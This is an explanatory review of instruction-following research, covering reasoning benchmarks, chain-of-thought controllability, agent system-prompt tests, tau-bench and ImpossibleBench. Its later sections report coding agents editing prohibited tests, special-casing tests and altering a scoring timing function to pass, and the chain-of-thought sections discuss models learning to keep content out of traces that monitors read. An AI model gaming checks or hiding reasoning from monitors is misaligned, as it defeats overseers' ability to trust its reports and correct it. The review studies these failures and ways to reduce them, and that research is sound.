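One possible explanation is that built-in reasoning works better than prompted reasoning, but Li and colleagues' results don't clearly support it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in reasoning lowered its IFEval score by only 0.4 points, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3. But step-by-step prompting also lowered the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 only slightly, by 0.4 and 0.9 points. The losses may be small because these models are so capable, whichever way they reason.

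Vasileva found that models didn't meet more constraints when they wrote a plan first. This is a little more evidence that prompting isn't equivalent to built-in reasoning, though it comes from different models and tasks.

Newer models may also reason about instructions better. Qwen3.5, which gained from reasoning, came out in 2026, while most of the models in *When Thinking Fails* date from 2024. But GPT-OSS 120B also gained from reasoning, and it came out in 2025. Results for the Qwen3 models, also from 2025, were mixed. Their thinking versions beat the Instruct versions on Inverse IFEval, but Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning hurt Qwen3-32B.

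The type of constraint is a better-supported explanation. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran IFEval on five Qwen3 and four Hunyuan models with built-in reasoning on and off, using the same weights and prompts. Reasoning lowered the Qwen3 models' task-level rates by 0.6 to 3.5 points and raised the Hunyuan models' rates by 0 to 3.3 points.

These small averages are the net result of larger changes in both directions. With Qwen3-8B, reasoning turned failures into passes on 5.2% of the prompts and passes into failures on 6.5%. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation, since Dong and colleagues found that the same model's results also changed between repeated runs.

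Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of constraint into three groups. Reasoning helped with "planning" constraints, which require counting or coordination across the whole answer, but hurt with "precision" constraints, which one stray word or comma can violate. He formed the groups after seeing Qwen3's results, so the pattern in those models is partly a result of how he chose the groups. The four Hunyuan models are a fairer test, and all of them gained 11 to 20 points on planning constraints and lost 5 to 10 points on precision constraints.

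Longer answers explain much of the loss on precision constraints, since they give the model more chances to make a mistake. In the Qwen3 models, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 when Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length. That comparison leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most, so it doesn't show exactly how much length contributed.

Many of the IFBench constraints used in ComplexIF require counting, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, so a model that drafts and checks its answer should do better on them. This explanation isn't perfect, because a small slip is also enough to fail those constraints. Still, an average gain from reasoning on ComplexIF and an average loss on IFEval are compatible if the two tests contain different mixes of constraints.

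Sampling could also account for part of the disagreement. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen3.5 9B reason at temperature 0, it gave no answer on 72.9% of the tasks because it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. With the developer's recommended settings, this happened on 2.1%. Li and colleagues used temperature 0, and Senthil Kumar did the equivalent by choosing the most likely token at every step. A few such loops could be enough to produce the small losses of the Qwen3 models.

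### What a controlled test would need

Senthil Kumar's experiment comes closest to a controlled test, but it doesn't include prompted reasoning. A fuller version would run the same weights with direct answers, with reasoning requested in the prompt, and with built-in reasoning. The prompts would have to include both kinds of constraint, chosen before anyone sees the results. Each condition would also need suitable sampling settings, several runs per prompt, and a separate count of answers cut off by the token limit.

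Researchers could isolate the effect of distance between the instruction and the answer by replacing the reasoning trace with irrelevant text of the same length. If compliance fell just as much, the content of the reasoning would not explain the drop.

Testing whether training erodes compliance requires a different experiment, starting with a model that already follows instructions well. One copy could be trained on math solutions with long reasoning traces and another on the same solutions without them. A third copy could be trained on the solutions with traces plus some requests that include constraints, which would show whether a little practice at following constraints prevents any loss of compliance.

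### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users may also want to control the reasoning trace, for instance to read it in their own language or limit its cost. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions about the trace, using 300 questions from mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. Each question came with one of six kinds of instruction: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capital letters, or use no commas.

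The six models were DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-235B, two sizes of GPT-OSS and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. On average, 15.6% of their reasoning traces followed the instructions, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to reasoning written out in the answer. Qwen3-235B did best on both, with 25.0% and 78.7%.

Compliance varied widely between instructions, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, and every model complied with that instruction more than 27% of the time. No model produced a reasoning trace in JSON or in capital letters. When told to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 began by discussing the limit and exceeded it in the first sentence.

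Models followed instructions in their reasoning traces less often when the questions were harder. Kwon and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with its compliance across the five sources of questions. The two were positively correlated for all six models, from 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.863 for Qwen3-235B, and remained so when the researchers adjusted for trace length. With only five points per model, the size of these correlations is very uncertain.

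The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples whose traces they had rewritten to follow the instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, but accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. Training on another 715 examples raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%.

### Control over traces in 2026

In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), Chen, McCarthy and colleagues tested 13 models on CoT-Control, a larger set of more than 13,000 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while working on a genetics problem, only 5% of the time. OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, added "and that's good" to the paper's title in its announcement, because people who monitor reasoning traces for signs of harmful plans need to know that a model can't easily hide them.

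No frontier model in that study complied more than 15.4% of the time. The traces often contained a note that the model was breaking the instruction, followed by more violations, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but compliance fell when models reasoned for longer.

Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude models were less able to control their reasoning traces as instructed than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the researchers guesses that this is either because the newer models had more reinforcement learning or because Anthropic had trained the older model's traces directly.

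The news site Forkast reports that compliance then rose sharply in OpenAI's models, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI confirms in its safety overview that Astra controls its reasoning text better than Sol.

Open models vary just as widely. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, gave models eight kinds of instruction about their reasoning traces and awarded partial credit for partial compliance. GLM-5.2 averaged 50.0%, Qwen3-32B 7.8% and Olmo 3.1 32B 2.9%. Most low-scoring traces broke the instruction with their first token. The Qwen and Olmo models almost always began with "Okay", even when told to reason differently, and that word breaks a rule to write in capitals or in Spanish.

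Across 12 models, those that were better at following instructions to avoid a word or the first person were, if anything, worse at instructions to add something or change the style. A model's average score can therefore mislead, because it depends on which kinds of instruction the test includes.

The effect of reinforcement learning on this ability isn't settled. In the CoT-Control study, a small Olmo model's compliance fell more than tenfold as it trained on mathematics. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase control. These findings could both be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards.

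*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests in which recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the recent models still struggled to do this when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

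## AgentIF and instructions to agents

Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and their developers often give them several pages of instructions. IFEval's prompts average 36 words, while an agent's system prompt can describe a dozen tools and set rules that apply only in certain situations. Mistakes can also be more serious, because an agent may cancel a flight or delete a file before anyone reads what it wrote.

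### How AgentIF works

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected the system prompts of 50 real agents. Forty came from GitHub, including those of the code editor Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus, and ten came from industrial applications. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each agent, and annotators rewrote them. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest has 15,630 words.

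The researchers classified every constraint twice, by how the prompt presents it and by what it concerns.

| Constraint | Example | GPT-4o | Range, 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plainly | Include the keyword "paper" | 58.0% | 45.6–59.8% |
| Conditional | Include it if the output exceeds 100 words | 35.1% | 24.3–41.5% |
| Implied by an example | Sample answers are in JSON, so answer in JSON | 80.8% | 50.5–87.0% |
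| About format | Put filenames in backticks | 65.8% | 42.0–66.1% |
| About meaning | Use language that children understand | 56.5% | 46.9–62.5% |
| About tools | Call only the listed functions | 43.2% | 39.8–45.7% |

AgentIF uses a program to check the simplest constraints and GPT-4o to judge those that depend on meaning. Some constraints need both. To check an abstract's length, for example, GPT-4o finds the abstract and a program counts its words. GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models tested, so any leniency towards its own answers would raise its score.

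AgentIF grades a single response to each instruction, so it can show whether a model begins a task as instructed, but not whether an agent keeps following its instructions over many steps.

### What the scores hide

On AgentIF, OpenAI's o1-mini met the most individual constraints, at 59.8%. GPT-4o met 58.5%, compared with 87.0% on IFEval. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, met every constraint in 27.2% of tasks, the highest rate of any model tested.

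GPT-4o fully followed 26.4% of the instructions. If it had met each of 12 constraints independently 58.5% of the time, it would have fully followed only about 0.2%, so its successes must be concentrated in certain instructions. Length is probably one reason. Qi and colleagues found that success generally fell as instructions grew longer, and no model fully followed more than a tiny share of those over 6,000 words. The overall rate is therefore too low an estimate for a short system prompt and far too high for a very long one.

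Few scores exist for newer models. The leaderboard on the AgentIF project page lists only the original 15 models. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 met 66.1% of the constraints but doesn't give a task-level rate, so it is unclear whether the model fully follows more than 30% of the instructions.

An improvement of less than eight points over GPT-4o is surprisingly small for a model about two years newer. Ren and colleagues also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 57.4% to 62.6% by training one copy to write increasingly difficult instructions and another to follow them. Unclear constraints or grading errors could hold every model's score down and produce such small differences, but the study doesn't test this.

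### Conditions and tools

A model can fail a conditional rule because it doesn't notice that the condition holds, or because it can't follow the rule itself. To separate these causes, Qi and colleagues removed the conditions from conditional constraints that four models had failed, then tested the models again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, and the researchers attribute these to misjudging the condition. In the rest, the model failed even when the rule always applied. Some answers may have changed only because the wording did, so the split is approximate.

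AgentIF grades a conditional constraint only when its condition holds, so it doesn't penalize a model for applying the constraint too broadly, for instance by adding a safety warning to every answer when only medical answers need one.

AgentIF also examined 50 tool errors from each of the four models. The most common errors were using a prohibited tool and leaving out a required one. Wrong tool names and invalid inputs were less common. Reasoning models left out required tools more often, perhaps because they relied on their existing knowledge.

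About a quarter of the instructions contain rules about other rules, such as a rule for choosing which of several constraints to follow. Models generally did worst when they had to choose one constraint and ignore the others.

### Rules over a whole coding session

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build software over several turns. Each of the 100 projects has a policy file with standing rules, and the user can add or replace up to two constraints at each turn. A project averages seven turns, with 13 constraints to check per turn. Scripts grade compliance, along with a judge agent that can inspect the project's files. Their verdicts matched people's on about 92% of sampled constraints.

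| Model | Constraints met, turns 1–2 | Turns 9–10 | All turns | Turns with every constraint met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 80.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 67.7% | 74.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 71.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 50.5% | 60.6% | 1.1% |

After the sixth turn, eight of the 11 models never met all of a turn's constraints. Conversation length is one likely cause, but constraints can also accumulate, and only the longer projects reach the last turns.

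A grader who looked only at the finished software would have missed most of these failures. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working program in 98% of projects, and 90.2% of the requested functions worked, but it met every constraint in fewer than one in eleven turns.

Models' compliance with rules in the policy file declined less over the session than their compliance with the user's instructions, so the file seems a better place for lasting rules. Models also had more trouble with a constraint that replaced an old one than with an entirely new one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the old constraint interferes with its replacement. In a software project, the existing code may also still follow the old rule.

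The score also depends on the program that runs the agent, so it measures the model and the program together. GLM-5.2 met every constraint in 12.7% of turns in Claude Code and in 6.7% in OpenCode, a similar program.

### A company's policy in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, giving them a company's written policy and tools for reading and changing its database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following private instructions about what the customer wants. The test has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

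In one task, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse but can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The company's software blocks some violations, such as charging a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. It doesn't enforce other rules, such as how many bags a passenger may check for free, so the agent has to apply them.

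The researchers wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct under the policy. A program compares the actual state with the correct one and checks whether the agent told the customer any required facts, such as the size of a refund. The rest of the conversation can vary, and no judge model is needed.

Under this method, a pass shows that the agent reached the outcome the policy requires, but not that it followed every rule. For example, the policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step and returns the right item still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

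### Why a 90% average is not dependable

To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the formula gives the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds.

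Suppose an agent attempts five tasks eight times each:

| Task | Successful runs | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 7 of 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 of 8 | 7% | 0% |
| Average | 90% | 71% | 60% |

The agent's pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs of a task include at least one success. Pass@4 might matter most to a developer who can check the results and keep a good one. But a customer-service agent usually gets one attempt with each customer, and its mistakes change real bookings. If it handled 1,000 similar requests a day with a 90% success rate, about 100 customers would get the wrong outcome.

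Pass^8 also depends on whether failures cluster in the same tasks. If the four failures had fallen on four different tasks, the average would still be 90%, but pass^8 would be 20%.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 for the shop was about 25%, which is low but much higher than the 2% expected if every run of every task had an independent 61% chance of success. GPT-4o could therefore do some tasks quite reliably. Other tests also use this measure. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of long tasks with many tools, reports large gaps between pass@3 and pass^3.

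### Newer versions and faulty answer keys

In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the customer can also use tools. *MUA-RL* (2025) compares this to technical support, where both sides can take actions that affect the outcome.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* extends the company's original test with banking tasks, for which the bank's rules are spread over 698 documents. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort did best but completed only about 25% of the tasks. When the testers supplied the exact documents for each task, success rose to only 40%, so applying the rules was a bigger problem than finding them. OpenAI has since released several models that may do better.

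Sierra also tested agents that speak with customers. With background noise and interruptions, voice agents succeeded on 26% to 38% of tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents with reasoning on the same tasks. Many of the voice agents' failures began when the agent misheard a name or email address, so these failures are weak evidence of whether it would have followed the policy.

Scores on the original airline tasks need particular caution. A leaderboard hosted by Princeton, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks because the others had problems such as ambiguous requests, dates that had already passed and wrong answer keys. Some answer keys required a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed. Sierra has since corrected tasks in the airline, shop and telecom sets, partly in response to an audit by Amazon.

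On the 26 remaining tasks, the accuracy of 13 agents ranged from 32.1% to 83.1%. More accurate agents weren't always more consistent. One agent with 78.5% accuracy scored 0.50 for outcome consistency, while the least accurate agent scored 0.69. An agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time, which is why pass^k counts only repeated success.

In December 2025, an agent's results were removed from a related leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, as invalid because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

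### Tests that contradict the specification

In Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues found that coding agents broke prohibitions and upper limits about as often (20.8%) as they failed rules that required an action or set a minimum (23.8%). The second kind accounted for 77% of all failures because it was much more common. These rates don't show why an agent broke a rule. To test whether an agent will break a rule to finish a task, researchers need tasks that the rule makes harder or impossible to finish.

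Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks in *ImpossibleBench* after reports of similar behavior in practice. One developer complained that a coding assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when the tests failed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had altered a timing function to trick the program scoring it. These brief accounts don't establish what limits the agents had been given, but the full instructions in ImpossibleBench are known.

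The researchers took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, a specification implies that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. In another version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. The researchers instructed them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

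So any agent that passed must have departed from its instructions. With a single altered test, GPT-5 passed 2.9% of tasks on LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming problems, and 76% on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files. With contradictory tests, the rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3.

When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder departed from their instructions, they mostly edited the tests, which was explicitly prohibited. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that obeyed this ban but violated the specification, such as writing code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer.

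### How much stricter wording helped

Zhong and colleagues compared four wordings of the instructions on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. All four banned changes to the tests. The loosest also told the agent to pass all tests, which it could do only by cheating. Another wording left out that demand, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of tasks. They apparently treated passing the tests as part of the job anyway.

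The strictest wording told agents to look for flawed tests, stop if they found one, and not adapt the code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under looser wording to 1%, and o3's fell to 33%. The wording had no statistically significant effect on performance on the original, solvable tasks.

Strict wording helped much less on SWE-bench, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A developer who tested the wording only on short tasks could easily have concluded that it solved the problem.

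Changing what the agent could do was often more effective. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from changing them and preserved performance, but agents could still cheat in other ways. The researchers also let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. With contradictory SWE-bench tests, this lowered the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

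### Missing, misreading and breaking a rule

When an agent oversteps a limit, the final result often doesn't show why. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent not to change the tests, and the agent changes one. It may have lost track of the rule, thought that the rule didn't cover an obviously mistaken test, or understood the rule and broken it to finish the task. Each explanation predicts that a different change would help:

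| Explanation | What should help | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent missed the rule | Repeating the rule just before the relevant step | Reminders in MMMT-IF raised compliance |
| It misread the rule's scope | Stating exactly when the rule applies | Removing conditions in AgentIF fixed over 30% of failures |
| It broke the rule to finish | Offering an acceptable way to stop | Flagging a task cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% |

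The evidence rarely isolates one explanation. The strictest wording in ImpossibleBench made the scope of the ban clearer but also allowed agents to stop, so GPT-5's fall to 1% fits both of the last two explanations. Under the looser wordings, an agent might reasonably have thought the tests showed what the user really wanted.

Misreading explains the cheating on SWE-bench less well, because the instructions there explicitly covered flawed tests. An agent that edited a test may have missed the rule, but it is harder to explain as an oversight when an agent wrote code to recognize a particular test. The large effect of the option to flag a task also suggests that OpenAI's models could often tell something was wrong and continued mainly because they had no easy way to stop.

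### What rewards for task success contribute

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to break rules even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an agent finishes a task 40% of the time when it keeps a rule and 70% of the time when it breaks it. If the reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, the agent averages 0.7 when it breaks the rule and 0.4 when it keeps it, so training makes violations more likely.

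A checker for violations changes this only if it catches enough of them. If it detects a share *d* of violations and withholds the reward for those, breaking the rule earns 0.7 × (1 − *d*) on average. Keeping the rule earns more only when *d* is above 43%. On an impossible task, an honest agent never earns the reward for finishing, so breaking the rule earns more on average even if the checker catches most violations, unless the agent also earns something for stopping and reporting the problem.

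Checking only the outcome creates the same risk in customer service. An agent trained on τ-bench's score would get the same reward whether or not it asked the customer to confirm before returning an item. Programs that check instructions can also reward the wrong behavior, as the answers from models trained with IF-RLVR showed.

ImpossibleBench offers some indirect support for this account. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised average success on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. More capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

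Task success and rule-following also don't usually conflict. In MTAC-IFBench, models that met more constraints tended to build software that worked better. None of these studies changed the reward used in training, so they can't show how much of the cheating that reward caused. A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one rewarded for finishing and the other only for finishing within the rules, and then test both on ImpossibleBench.

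Some developers already train and measure rule-following separately from task completion. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding behavioral requirements to the system messages of coding tasks, then using a judge to check everything the agent did against each requirement. The developers tracked both how often the agent completed the task and how often it followed the requirements, so they could see if one rate fell while the other rose.
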